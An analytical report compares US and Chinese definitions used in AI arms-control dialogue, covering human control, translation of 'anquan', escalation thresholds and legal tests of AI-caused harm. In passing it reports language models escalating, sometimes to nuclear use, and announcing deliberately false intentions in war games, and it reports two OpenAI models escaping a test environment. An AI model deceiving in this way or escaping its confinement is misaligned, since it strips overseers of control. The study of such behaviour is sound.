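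The American definition is broad but does little to constrain the Pentagon, because the directive does not ban the weapons it covers. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A ban on the narrow Chinese category would also do little to constrain China, because humanitarian law already forbids attacks that make no distinction between soldiers and civilians, so few lawful weapons could have all five features. The working paper says the reason for caution is that general prohibitions might damage countries' legitimate defence capabilities.

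The entries don't show whether the two countries' doctrines differ as well. The Pentagon's directive applies to American forces, but the Chinese paper is a negotiating position and doesn't explain how Chinese commanders should use autonomous weapons. Schneider said in January 2025 that the United States had already published policies on military AI, but the dialogue had yet to receive comparable public statements from the Chinese side.

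### Meaningful human control

The American team drew on a think-tank primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for its entry on "meaningful human control". The entry has three components: operators make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to make sure their actions are lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, ensure effective control.

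In the Chinese entry, the group first warns that the term comes from scholars' papers and is not an official military term. The group understands it to mean that humans confirm what the system is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target, when it locks on and before it strikes. The system may not rely exclusively on its own predictions or those of its sensors.

The American definition is about how good the human decision is, while the Chinese one is about when people have to make it. A trained officer might study an area, check that an attack is lawful and launch a well-tested drone to destroy the radars there, leaving the drone to choose its targets and when to strike. This would probably meet the American definition, but it would fail the Chinese one because nobody confirms the strike. An operator who confirms every target, lock-on and strike within two seconds, looking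 at a screen that shows only a coloured box, would meet the Chinese definition but not the American one.

Neither definition is stricter overall, and a negotiator could combine them by requiring informed confirmation at each critical point. The difference is closest to a doctrinal one, because it concerns how people and machines should divide the work of targeting. Neither government has adopted its scholars' definition, so the difference is not one of government policy.

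A comparison of official policy has to use other entries. The American phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the glossary lists separately. The nearest Chinese term is "controllability", also listed as "human control", which means that people can direct, supervise, suspend or terminate an AI system's behaviour. For this term, the footnotes in the Chinese original cite Foreign Ministry position papers from 2021 and 2022. A Chinese defence ministry spokesperson similarly said in March 2026 that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

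American and Chinese policy may really differ here. An American commander could argue that deciding once, before launch, to use a missile that nobody can recall is an appropriate exercise of judgment. That decision would not count as control in the Chinese sense, because nobody could terminate the attack. But China has many such missiles, and it probably would not apply its definition to them so literally.

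Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, one of the dialogue's Chinese participants, wants to go beyond parallel definitions. In September 2026 Jiang called for a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries could not use the same language to justify different levels of machine autonomy (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposal. Two months later Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in major military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

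### What the translations change

CISS published its first list in Chinese and English, and the two versions don't always match. The Chinese heading for "meaningful human control" literally means "purposeful human control". This loses part of the English meaning, because an operator can approve a strike on purpose without understanding it. The Chinese entry also says that humans make the final confirmation at each critical point, and the English version leaves out "final".

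The entry on acceptable weapons has a more serious mismatch. In English, these weapons must allow "human intervention at any time", while in Chinese, humans must be able to suspend their operation at any time. A drone that its operator can redirect but not halt would satisfy only the English version, so an American who reads no Chinese would think that China asks for less than it does.

The best-known problem is the word *anquan* (安全), which can mean either "safety" or "security". English speakers who work on AI usually use "safety" for protection against accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" for protection against attackers. The CISS translators had to choose between the two each time. Their two entries on autonomous weapons draw on the same Chinese working paper, but *anquan* becomes "safely" in one and "secure" in the other. In the entry on trustworthy AI, a phrase about keeping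 society safe became "social security", which most Americans understand to mean pensions.

The choice matters when a word sets the scope of an agreement. Suppose the two governments agreed to notify each other of serious "AI safety incidents", and the Chinese text used *anquan*, which covers both safety and security. If thieves stole the weights of a powerful American model, a Chinese official could reasonably expect to be notified, but an American official could reasonably reply that the theft was a security incident and the agreement covered only safety. This disagreement is purely about wording, and the drafters could prevent it by naming both accidents and attacks.

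The Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, can make the two sides look closer than they are. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) discusses a Chinese industry pledge whose English version promises "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace took the pledge as a sign that leading developers in both countries had reached a surprising consensus on safeguards against catastrophic risks. China Media Project welcomed the search for common ground but warned that it should not lead people to overlook how China views AI and its strategic importance. Readers need the details of a pledge to keep AI *anquan* to tell whether it concerns systems that escape human control, hackers or both.

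Some errors are simple slips. The English version of the Chinese team's text on loss of control warns of what terrorists could learn "without insufficient management", the opposite of what the Chinese says. A reader will probably guess the right meaning there, but would not notice from the English alone that "final" was missing.

### What came of earlier glossaries

American and Chinese scientists had already written a joint glossary on nuclear security. The National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008) has about 1,000 terms and builds on 20 years of discussions between the two groups. The work took two years, according to Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009). For most entries, the team matched an English term to a Chinese one. One of the hardest entries was "assassin's mace", a Chinese expression for a weapon or trick that can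 defeat a stronger opponent.

The National Academies credit this project with leading to an official glossary of key nuclear terms by the governments of the United States, China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom. The five governments presented it at the 2015 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This seems to be the precedent Xiao had in mind, although Xiao dated it to 2022. Even the official glossary did not bring agreement on policy, and the conference ended without a consensus document.

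American and Russian experts tried the joint method on cyber terms. The EastWest Institute, a think tank in New York, and Moscow State University published 20 agreed definitions in 2011 and a second edition in 2014 that brought the total to 40. They even agreed on a definition of "cyber war", but no official glossary comparable to the nuclear one followed. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity expert on the Chinese side of the AI dialogue, said at the Brookings event that governments had spent a long time on rules for responsible behaviour in cyberspace. Compliance was hard to verify, so they ended up accusing each other of breaking the rules, and better definitions would not have helped much with that.

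The nuclear scientists had the advantage of an older field, in which many terms already had settled technical meanings. They also had time, and the governments' glossary came seven years after theirs. If an official AI glossary took as long to follow the first Brookings and CISS lists, it would appear in 2031, and by then many of the entries would be out of date.

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps to fund the AI dialogue, told the Brookings event that this progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". The timing fits, since the lists had appeared less than three months earlier. But the experts had reached the same understanding by the spring of 2024, before either list was public, and neither list has an entry on nuclear weapons or their command.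 Kahl made the more modest claim that participants in the dialogue had agreed on the principle and that the two presidents later endorsed it. If the project did influence them, the years of conversation probably mattered more than the definitions.

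## Defining escalation between states

The American half of the Brookings and Tsinghua glossary has separate entries for intentional and unintentional escalation. Both concern conflict escalation, the growth of a confrontation between states. Brookings defines escalation as intentional when a state deliberately increases the intensity or scope of military activities, and the increase either crosses a threshold "considered significant by one or more of the participants" or provokes a response that crosses one. Escalation is unintentional if the state did not intend to cross the threshold or did not anticipate that its actions would do so.

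To apply these entries to a real event, an official would need to know whether military activity increased, whether the increase or the reply to it crossed a threshold, whether any participant considers that threshold significant, and what the acting state intended. Satellites and radar can show that activity increased, but the other three points depend largely on what people in two governments were thinking.

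### Where the wording comes from

The American team adapted its wording from *A Vocabulary of Escalation* (Radin, Demus and Evans, 2024), a primer for military staff officers by RAND, an American research organisation. Much of the wording is older. The US Air Force commissioned RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008) after escalation in a 2004 war game surprised even the people running it. *Dangerous Thresholds* defined escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of *conflict* that crosses a threshold one or more participants consider significant.

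The glossary's definition is narrower than the 2008 study's because it refers to "military activities" instead of "conflict". Morgan and colleagues distinguish vertical escalation, such as using heavier weapons, from horizontal escalation, which spreads the fighting to new places. They also include political escalation, such as adopting more extreme war aims. If a government that had wanted to move a border announced that it now wanted to overthrow its neighbour, it would have escalated by their definition, but not by the glossary's until its forces acted.

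The glossary is broader in another respect, because the 2008 definition doesn't mention provoked responses. Suppose the United States sends two destroyers through a strait instead of the usual one, and China fires a missile into the water nearby. If nobody considers a second destroyer significant in itself, only China has escalated under the 2008 definition. Under the glossary, the United States has escalated too, because its increase in activity provoked a response that crossed a threshold, so each government could cite the entry to accuse the other of escalation.

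### Misjudgements and accidents

The 2008 study divides escalation into three types, and the glossary into two. The study's types call for different remedies.

| Type | What happens | Historical example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A state knows it is crossing a threshold and thinks it worthwhile | Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War | Deterrence |
| Inadvertent | A state means to act but doesn't realise that the other side will see the act as escalation | The UN advance into North Korea in 1950, which brought China into the war | Making thresholds clear |
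| Accidental | Leaders never intended the act at all | German bombers hitting London by mistake in August 1940, after which Britain bombed Berlin | Rules of engagement, training and command |

The glossary's "unintentional escalation" covers both inadvertent and accidental escalation, so readers can't tell from the term which remedy would help. A clearer warning from Beijing might have stopped the UN advance in 1950, but warnings would not have stopped the German crews from bombing London, because they did not intend to bomb it. Remedies can also conflict. Morgan and colleagues note that measures to deter a deliberate attack may make accidents more likely, while reassurances meant to prevent a misunderstanding may encourage a rival to take more risks.

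The simpler scheme, which groups accidents with misjudgements, may be enough for a rival government. A rival often cannot tell the two apart from outside, and may only need to know that the other government didn't want a bigger confrontation. But a government trying to prevent another case needs to distinguish them.

The reported case of the Chinese freighter and the chatbot fits neither scheme well. The commanders meant to board the ship, and presumably knew that China would object. Under the glossary, boarding it would have been intentional escalation, even though the only reason for it was an error. Morgan and colleagues note that deliberate escalation in response to false information resembles an accident in some ways. AI systems that supply information to officers are likely to produce more such cases than systems that fire weapons by themselves, because far more decisions depend on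 information.

### Ladders and wormholes

Negotiators could list the steps of escalation instead of defining a threshold if confrontations always grew in the same order. The best-known list is the "escalation ladder" that the American strategist Herman Kahn drew up in 1965. It has 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" to all-out nuclear war, and more than half involve some use of nuclear weapons. An article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review applies the ladder to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and raises the question of whether the idea has lasted because it explains so much or because nobody can test it.

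Morgan and colleagues have two objections to the ladder as a metaphor for escalation. First, many acts have no agreed order. For example, it is unclear whether the first conventional bombing of a city is a higher rung than the first gas attack on a military target. Second, climbing a ladder takes deliberate effort, whereas states often escalate without meaning to and find it hard to stop. Morgan and colleagues prefer the image of someone crossing the side of a steep ravine, with the worst outcome at the bottom.

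In *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, Rebecca Hersman (2020) argues that the escalation ladder assumes states respond in proportion and share the same ideas about deterrence. Hersman argues that a crisis may instead jump from disinformation or a cyberattack straight to a strategic confrontation, as if through a wormhole. In one version, leaders act on a convincing forgery before anyone exposes it. Hersman mentions a fake image that appeared after American military vehicles collided during a NATO exercise in Lithuania, and that suggested the Americans had killed a local child. The argument is mostly about what could happen. The Lithuanian case is good evidence that people try such forgeries, but not that one can start a war.

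If Hersman is right, the phrase "military activities" weakens the glossary's definition. Civilians who spread a forged video are not carrying out military activities. Under the definition, a government that believed the video and moved its missiles would therefore be the first to escalate, and the government behind the forgery could truthfully say so.

### A threshold in someone else's mind

Morgan and colleagues stress that thresholds exist in the minds of the participants. During NATO's bombing of Bosnian Serb forces in 1995, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target because they suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation. Allies can also misjudge each other. Italy refused to host American F-117 stealth fighters during the same campaign because it considered them highly escalatory, while American officers saw little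 difference between bombs dropped from an F-117 and from an F-16.

A threshold may be unclear even in hindsight. Historians long assumed that China entered the Korean War because UN forces were approaching the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. Later work with Chinese records suggested that China's threshold was the 38th parallel, much further south. Sometimes no threshold exists yet. According to Morgan and colleagues, American leaders may not know how they would respond to the destruction of their satellites until it happens.

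The glossary's entries are a sensible description of how escalation works, but they would make a poor rule. If they were used as an operational definition, officials would observe military activities, and any participant could decide where the threshold lies and whether it had been crossed. Two governments that promised not to escalate would have no way to look up the limits they had agreed to, and each could claim afterwards that the other had crossed one.

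Governments can reduce the problem by stating their thresholds. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the United States warned Saddam Hussein not to use chemical weapons, which clarified a threshold and threatened punishment for crossing it. But a government that publishes its thresholds also tells its rival how far the rival can safely go, and may have to admit a weakness. In the 1980s, for example, an American scholar warned that a conventional war in Europe might leave Moscow afraid of a nuclear first strike, which Soviet leaders could hardly have said themselves.

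Rival states often discover each other's escalation thresholds by crossing them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025) cites a war game about Taiwan in which each side crossed red lines it didn't know the other had. Better-worded definitions would not have revealed where those lines were.

### Control and stability in Chinese writing

Chinese military writers discuss much of this subject under the term "war control" (战争控制). *Planning for Escalation*, from NBR, an American think tank on Asia, finds that Chinese civilian and military authors over two decades have been confident that a country can control escalation with the right tools and conditions. It describes Chinese planners as more averse to uncertainty than to risk. Morgan and colleagues, by contrast, think that leaders can rarely if ever control escalation, because every party to a conflict can affect it,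 and can only hope to manage it.

This is a difference in causal beliefs. An officer who thinks escalation is controllable may see a limited strike as a way to end a crisis, while one who doesn't will see it as a gamble. A shared definition would not remove that difference. The two countries probably differ less in practice. In 2008 Morgan and colleagues found that operational doctrine in both countries stressed surprise, speed and deep strikes, and that neither doctrine seemed to consider how an adversary might react in a limited war.

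"Strategic stability", a related term in the American glossary, does differ in meaning between the American and Chinese sources. Brookings defines it as an impermanent condition in which neither actor has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other. Two Chinese scholars, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, use a broader concept in their article on how American military AI affects stability between China and the United States. *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025) assesses both crisis stability, which concerns the temptation to strike first, and arms-race stability, which concerns the pressure to build more weapons.

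If both countries were racing to put AI into their missile forces but neither would gain anything by attacking, their relationship would be stable under the American entry but would fail half of Ding and Jiang's test. If the two governments then promised not to deploy AI systems that "undermine strategic stability", China could object to an American system that it would have to match, and the United States could reply that the system gave nobody a reason to attack. Each would be using the term correctly by its own scholars' standards. A glossary does help in this case, because negotiators could write "arms race" if they meant that.

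The American entry also does not cover accidents. A faulty AI system could start a war between two countries even if neither had a rational incentive to fight, and under this definition their relationship would have counted as stable until the fighting began.

### What AI changes

Accidents and misunderstandings between armed forces are much older than AI, but AI adds more ways for an event to happen without anyone intending it and leaves less time to find out how it happened. Radin and colleagues warn that autonomous systems and cyber weapons may make crises less stable by speeding up decisions and making it harder to tell who did what.

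Johnson gives a fictional example, a "Flash War" in 2030 that begins when a Taiwanese patrol boat and an unmanned Chinese vessel collide. The collision could have several explanations.

| Explanation | Type in the 2008 study |
|---|---|
| Chinese commanders ordered the vessel to ram the boat | Deliberate |
| They ordered it to sail very close and didn't expect Taiwan to mind | Inadvertent |
| Its navigation software failed | Accidental |
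| An outsider fed it false data | None fits well |

The patrol boat's crew could not tell the four cases apart. A human captain could radio an apology that might sound convincing, but an unmanned vessel has no captain to do this, and the Chinese commanders may not know the explanation if they can't reconstruct why the software steered as it did. Because the glossary sorts escalation by what a state intended, nobody could apply it in such a case until engineers had finished an investigation.

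In Johnson's story there is no time for one. The AI-enabled command system on the Chinese side classifies the collision as a deliberate provocation and recommends countermeasures. Taiwan's systems classify the countermeasures as aggression and automatically deploy coastal missile batteries. Officers cannot keep up with the recommendations, and within 48 hours there is a limited nuclear exchange. The story shows how errors could reinforce each other, but not how likely this is. It also assumes that both governments let software determine how quickly they act. China is one of seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which makes the nuclear exchange less plausible than the story's beginning.

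### A crisis defined by doubt

The American glossary has an entry for situations like the Flash War, which it calls an "out of control AI-powered military crisis". Brookings gives two ways for one to arise:

- The design or technical failure of an AI-powered military asset sets off a technological chain reaction that governments cannot stop quickly, or at all.
- A government uses such an asset, whether on purpose, by accident or without authorisation, and governments have low confidence that they can tell which of their own actions will be escalatory, or whether another actor's escalatory actions are intentional.

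The chain-reaction test is fairly concrete, although "quickly" needs a numerical limit. The low-confidence test is more unusual because it depends on what governments think of their own judgement. Under this test, a situation is a crisis when officials no longer trust themselves to interpret it, even if the AI system works perfectly.

Defining it this way makes sense because officials who know that they can't interpret events are in a dangerous position, whatever the cause. But the test is hard for anyone else to apply. The entry doesn't specify how low confidence must be, or whether it's enough for one government to be in doubt. A government also has strong reason to hide its doubts from a rival during a confrontation.

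The test is probably both too broad and too narrow. If American leaders can't predict their own response to an attack on their satellites, low confidence is normal, and almost any serious use of military AI could qualify. But the test can also miss governments that are confident and wrong. If officials on both sides of the Flash War had trusted their systems completely, the test would not have been met even as the missiles were being readied. That would arguably be the worst case, because a government that feels no doubt has no reason to stop and check whether it is wrong.

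The entry would work better as advice to one government than as a condition that two governments have to verify. If a government is advised to call the other side when it is unsure whether the other side's actions were intentional, the two do not need to agree on the facts, because only the caller has to know that it is unsure.

### Measuring escalation

Researchers who study how AI models behave in crises have to define the threshold so that they have something to count. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran war games in which language models, now several generations old, acted for invented nations. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

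Jensen and colleagues tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In their 76 escalation scenarios, a model advises a nuclear-armed state and has five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. They group these options into three tiers (none, conventional and nuclear) and don't rank threat and use within a tier. Their main measure is the share of answers in the nuclear tier, which ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

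A single figure of this kind hides differences in what the models recommended. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers, more than any other model, but it also had the highest rate of recommending the use of nuclear weapons, at 1.9%. Whether Gemini is the most or the least escalatory of the eight depends on how much worse a nuclear strike is than a threat.

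The answers were also unstable. When the researchers asked the same question five times, reordering the options each time, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could reflect a sensible reading of North Korea's position or a stereotype, and the researchers say their design can't distinguish between the two. A government that relied on such advice would find it harder to predict its own behaviour, let alone explain its thresholds to a rival.

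*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a finer scale, a 30-option version of Kahn's ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, choosing from these options each turn. They were given a description of each option but not its number, so they had to judge which acts were more escalatory. Before acting, each model also announced an intention, which could be deliberately false. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when it was losing, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

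Payne's game also included accidents. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one and told only that model, so its opponent saw just the action. In this simplified version of the problem in the Flash War, the side that has the accident always learns of it, but a real government might not.

Scales like these could not easily serve as the trigger in an agreement. In a simulation, the researcher writes every option and decides how they compare, and no player can object, as a state could, that an act in the middle of the scale was intolerable. Any scale that adds acts together also needs a weight for each act. Suppose using conventional force counts for 5 points and threatening nuclear force for 20. A state that uses conventional force five times scores 25 points, so it has escalated more than a state that makes one nuclear threat. If the threat counts for 30,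 the order is reversed. No observation can show which weight is correct, because the weights represent how bad each side thinks the acts are.

The coarse categories are more promising. Jensen and colleagues adapted theirs from a scholarly database of disputes between states, which separates threats of force from uses of force. Both governments can usually establish whether a ship has opened fire. A rule based only on these categories would miss thresholds that matter to only one side, such as the use of Tomahawks in Bosnia, but the two governments would at least apply it the same way.

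Governments could also compare their views using a long list like Payne's, much as the American and Chinese experts used their glossaries. Each side would rank the same 30 acts separately, and they would then compare the rankings. One side is most likely to escalate without realising it where the rankings differ most. The obvious obstacle is secrecy. For example, RAND's *Understanding Escalation* describes a framework for judging how escalatory an American policy would be, based on earlier scholarship and six historical crises and wars. RAND's researchers used it to assess real policy options in space and the Indo-Pacific, but gave the results only to the sponsors.

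### A civilian ship that looks like a threat

Between 2024 and 2025, Chinese and European experts discussed a scenario that tests most of these definitions. Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) describes a military AI decision-support system, software that analyses information and recommends actions to officers, that misidentifies civilian ships. The participants worried about poor training data, automated decisions and the lack of standard procedures for countries to contact each other after such an incident. The summary does not set out how each side would see the event, but an invented example can illustrate this.

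A European frigate is patrolling a strait after a warning about mines. Its software identifies a Chinese trawler as a disguised minelayer, and the captain accepts the identification and fires warning shots. The trawler's crew calls for help, and China sends two armed coast guard ships.

The European government sees the shots as a modest and lawful response to a minelayer, and it doesn't think it has crossed any threshold. The arrival of armed ships seems to it to confirm that the trawler was no ordinary fishing boat, and it believes China has escalated.

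The Chinese government sees a foreign warship shooting at fishermen from close enough to see their nets, which obviously crosses a threshold. It has no reason to suspect a software error, and if the Europeans later blame one, that may sound like an excuse. In its view, the Europeans escalated on purpose and the coast guard was protecting Chinese citizens.

Under the American glossary, both governments can be right that the other escalated, because a threshold counts if any participant considers it significant. They would still disagree about intention if they stopped using the word "escalation", because they dispute whether the captain knew that the ship was a trawler. The frigate's logs could settle that, but only the Europeans have them.

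The event would not at first count as an out of control AI-powered military crisis. There has been a technical failure, but no chain reaction that governments can't stop, and both governments are confident in their reading of events, although each is wrong about something. By the glossary's standard, it might become such a crisis when a European officer looks at the trawler's registration and starts to have doubts, even though the officer would then be closer to understanding what happened.

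If a Chinese destroyer fired near a Danish fishing boat instead, each government would probably make the other's argument. This suggests that much of the dispute comes from who holds the information, and less from European or Chinese ideas of escalation.

Some proposed remedies would not help in the frigate case. Jiang's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* proposes a mechanism between China and the United States for emergencies involving unmanned equipment and space assets. Even if China and Europe copied it, it would not obviously apply to a crewed frigate that had followed bad advice. Clarifying thresholds would not help either, since the Europeans already knew that China would object to anyone shooting at its fishermen. In the terms of the 2008 study, this was accidental escalation, which Morgan and colleagues attribute to mistakes such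 as misidentified targets. The remedy lies in how the navy runs its ships. The experts in the China-Europe dialogue recommended slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages to leave room for human judgement. On the frigate, that could mean requiring an officer to look at the trawler through binoculars before anyone fires.

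## Defining when AI caused a harm and who answers for it

In the example of the European frigate, software mistook a Chinese trawler for a minelayer and the captain fired warning shots. Suppose one of the shots had injured a fisherman. An official reporting the incident would have to decide whether AI caused the injury, and different tests of causation sometimes give different results. China would also want to know which government had to answer for it. That is easy to settle when the AI system belongs to a navy, but much harder when it belongs to a private company.

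### Would it have happened anyway?

The usual legal test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the supposed cause. If the captain would have held fire without the software's report, the report caused the injury. The captain's decision and the warning about mines were also causes, because the test allows an event to have more than one.

The test needs a comparison, and "without the AI" can mean two things. If the frigate had no such software, an officer would have identified the trawler by eye and might have made the same mistake. If the software had worked properly, it would have reported a trawler and nobody would have fired. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) use the first comparison in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, where they ask whether a harm would have occurred "but for the AI". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which interprets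 a reporting duty in the EU's AI law, uses the second. It counts a malfunction as a cause if a properly working system would have prevented the harm "in its concrete form", or probably would have. The choice matters most for systems that make fewer mistakes than people. A navy could truthfully say that its software caused this injury and that more fishermen would have been hurt without it.

The "but for" test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose a lookout made the same mistake as the software at the same moment, and the captain would have fired on either report. The captain would still have fired if only one of them had made the error, so by this test neither error caused the injury, a result hardly anyone accepts.

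The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed in the 1980s, avoids this problem. Under this test, something is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the harm, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. The software's report, an order to stop minelayers and a working gun were together enough to produce the shot, but the order and the gun would not have been enough without the report. The software's report was therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so was the lookout's.

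The word "sufficient" makes the test hard to apply. Someone has to know that a captain who receives such a report will fire, but captains vary, and a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The test also counts many things as causes, since the gun belongs to the set as much as the software does.

### Writing the causes as equations

In another version of the story, the software's report arrives at 10:00 and the captain acts on it, while the lookout's equally mistaken report arrives at 10:01. "But for" again clears the software, because without it the captain would have fired a minute later. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl handle such cases by describing the situation in equations. Each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

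- acted on software = software report
- acted on lookout = lookout report × (1 − acted on software)
- shot = 1 if the captain acted on either report, otherwise 0

Under Halpern's 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, A is an actual cause of B if three conditions hold. First, both A and B happened. Second, changing A would have prevented B, either on its own or with some other variables held at their actual values. Third, A has no unnecessary parts.

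In this story the captain never acted on the lookout's report, so the variable for acting on it can be held at 0. Removing the software's report then prevents the shot, so that report is a cause. The same test does not make the lookout's report a cause, because the captain had already fired in response to the software's. When the two reports arrive together, the definition treats the pair as the cause and each report as part of it.

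The answer depends on which equations the analyst chooses. An analyst who left out the two "acted on" variables and wrote only that either report leads to a shot could no longer use the definition to distinguish the software's role from the lookout's. European and Chinese investigators could accept every entry in the ship's log and still write different equations, but they would see which equation they disagreed about.

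The Commission's phrase "in its concrete form" is a cruder solution. Under it, a shot at 10:00 is a different event from a shot at 10:01, so the software caused the one that happened. But defining events this narrowly makes anything that affected the timing a cause too, including a cook who delayed the captain on the stairs.

Timing matters in real cases too. Gomez and colleagues describe a hacking group linked to the Chinese state that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to speed up espionage in several countries. Without it, the group might still have broken into some of the same networks later. Whether AI caused those break-ins depends on whether a later break-in counts as the same harm.

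### What someone could have foreseen

All these tests let in remote causes, so the law usually holds people responsible only for the kinds of harm they could reasonably have foreseen. The Commission's draft similarly limits causation to cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes incidents caused by unexpected user errors. For example, the system is an indirect cause of harm to a patient if a doctor relies on its wrong analysis of a scan, but not if the doctor unexpectedly misreads a correct analysis.

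Foreseeability is a weak guide to responsibility for harm from a new technology because people have little experience of what goes wrong. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models left the confined environment in which the company was testing them, which its developers had not anticipated. A rule based on what developers expected would reward those who had thought least about the dangers. Courts therefore tend to ask what a reasonable person would have expected, and after the July incident a developer will find it harder to call such an escape unforeseeable.

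### "Leads to" and "materially contribute"

According to *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act also uses "leads to", but narrows the cause to "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system".

The OECD and EU definitions both use the words "directly or indirectly leads to", but they may differ on a tool that makes fake sexual images of real people on request. The tool's use leads to harm, so the case fits the OECD definition. The Commission's draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. On that reading, the case might fall outside the EU definition, because the tool works as its users want.

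The word "indirectly" covers cases where a person makes the final decision. The Commission gives the example of a credit-scoring system that wrongly marks someone as unreliable, and a lender then refuses them a loan. The OECD would count American forces' near-boarding of the freighter as an AI hazard, because its definition covers events that "could plausibly lead to" harm. This requires a believable route to harm, but not proof of causation.

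California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to deaths, injuries or damage on a very large scale, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law doesn't define a material contribution. British courts have treated a contribution to a disease as material if it was more than negligible, even when nobody could show that the patient would have stayed healthy without it. If a California court took a similar view, the phrase would cover many cases that the "but for" test leaves out.

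SB 53 also has an exclusion for information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose AI model. A company therefore cannot use the exclusion just because an attacker could have learned the same recipe from another company's chatbot. The exclusion does apply if the recipe is in a public library book, even if the attacker learned it from a chatbot and would never have read the book.

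The following table compares the two phrases, but not how much harm each law requires. It uses the Commission's interpretation of "leads to" and the interpretation British courts might give "materially contribute".

| Case | "Directly or indirectly leads to" | "Materially contribute" |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on it | Yes | Yes |
| Two companies' agents malfunction and each sends a command that would shut down a power station by itself | Neither | Both |
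| A chatbot malfunctions and gives an attacker a recipe that another chatbot would also have given | No | Probably |
| A chatbot malfunctions and gives an attacker a recipe that is also in public libraries | Only if the attacker would not have found it anyway | No, because of the exclusion |

SB 53 uses other causal terms besides "materially contribute". Developers must report the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident if it "results in" death or injury, and loss of control if it is "causing" death or injury. A court could read those words as requiring "but for" causation, or decide that the legislators meant the same thing by them as by "materially contribute".

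### One conversation and a whole population

The "but for" test works best for a short chain of events, as on the frigate, and works badly when a person talks to a chatbot every evening for months and then has a psychotic episode. The person may also have slept badly, lost a job or had a family history of psychosis. Nobody can observe the same months without the chatbot, and removing any single conversation would probably have changed nothing. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the "but for" question cannot be answered for an individual interaction.

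It can sometimes be answered for a population. Suppose that 5 in every 100,000 users of a chatbot have a psychotic episode in a year, compared with 2 in every 100,000 similar people who don't use it. The rate ratio, RR, is the rate among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed, in this case 5/2 = 2.5. The attributable fraction is the share of cases among the exposed that would not have occurred without the exposure:

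1 − 1/RR = 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6, or 60%

With 10 million users, there would be 500 cases a year. About 200 would have happened anyway and 300 are due to the chatbot, but no one can say which 300. The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- Without the chatbot, users would have had the same rate as non-users.
- Researchers detected cases equally well in both groups. If a company searches its users' conversations for signs of illness and nobody watches the non-users, it will find more cases among users.
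- The chatbot doesn't prevent episodes in some people. If it does, 300 is the number it caused minus the number it prevented.
- The chatbot doesn't bring forward episodes that would have happened later in the year. If it does, it contributed to more than 60% of the cases.

The weakest assumption is that the two groups are alike. Suppose the chatbot has no effect, but lonely people have a rate of 8 per 100,000 and everyone else has a rate of 1. If four in seven users are lonely and only one in seven non-users is, the rates are exactly 5 for users and 2 for non-users. The formula still gives 60%, but the true figure is zero. An illness may also cause chatbot use, if people in its early stages turn to a chatbot because of it.

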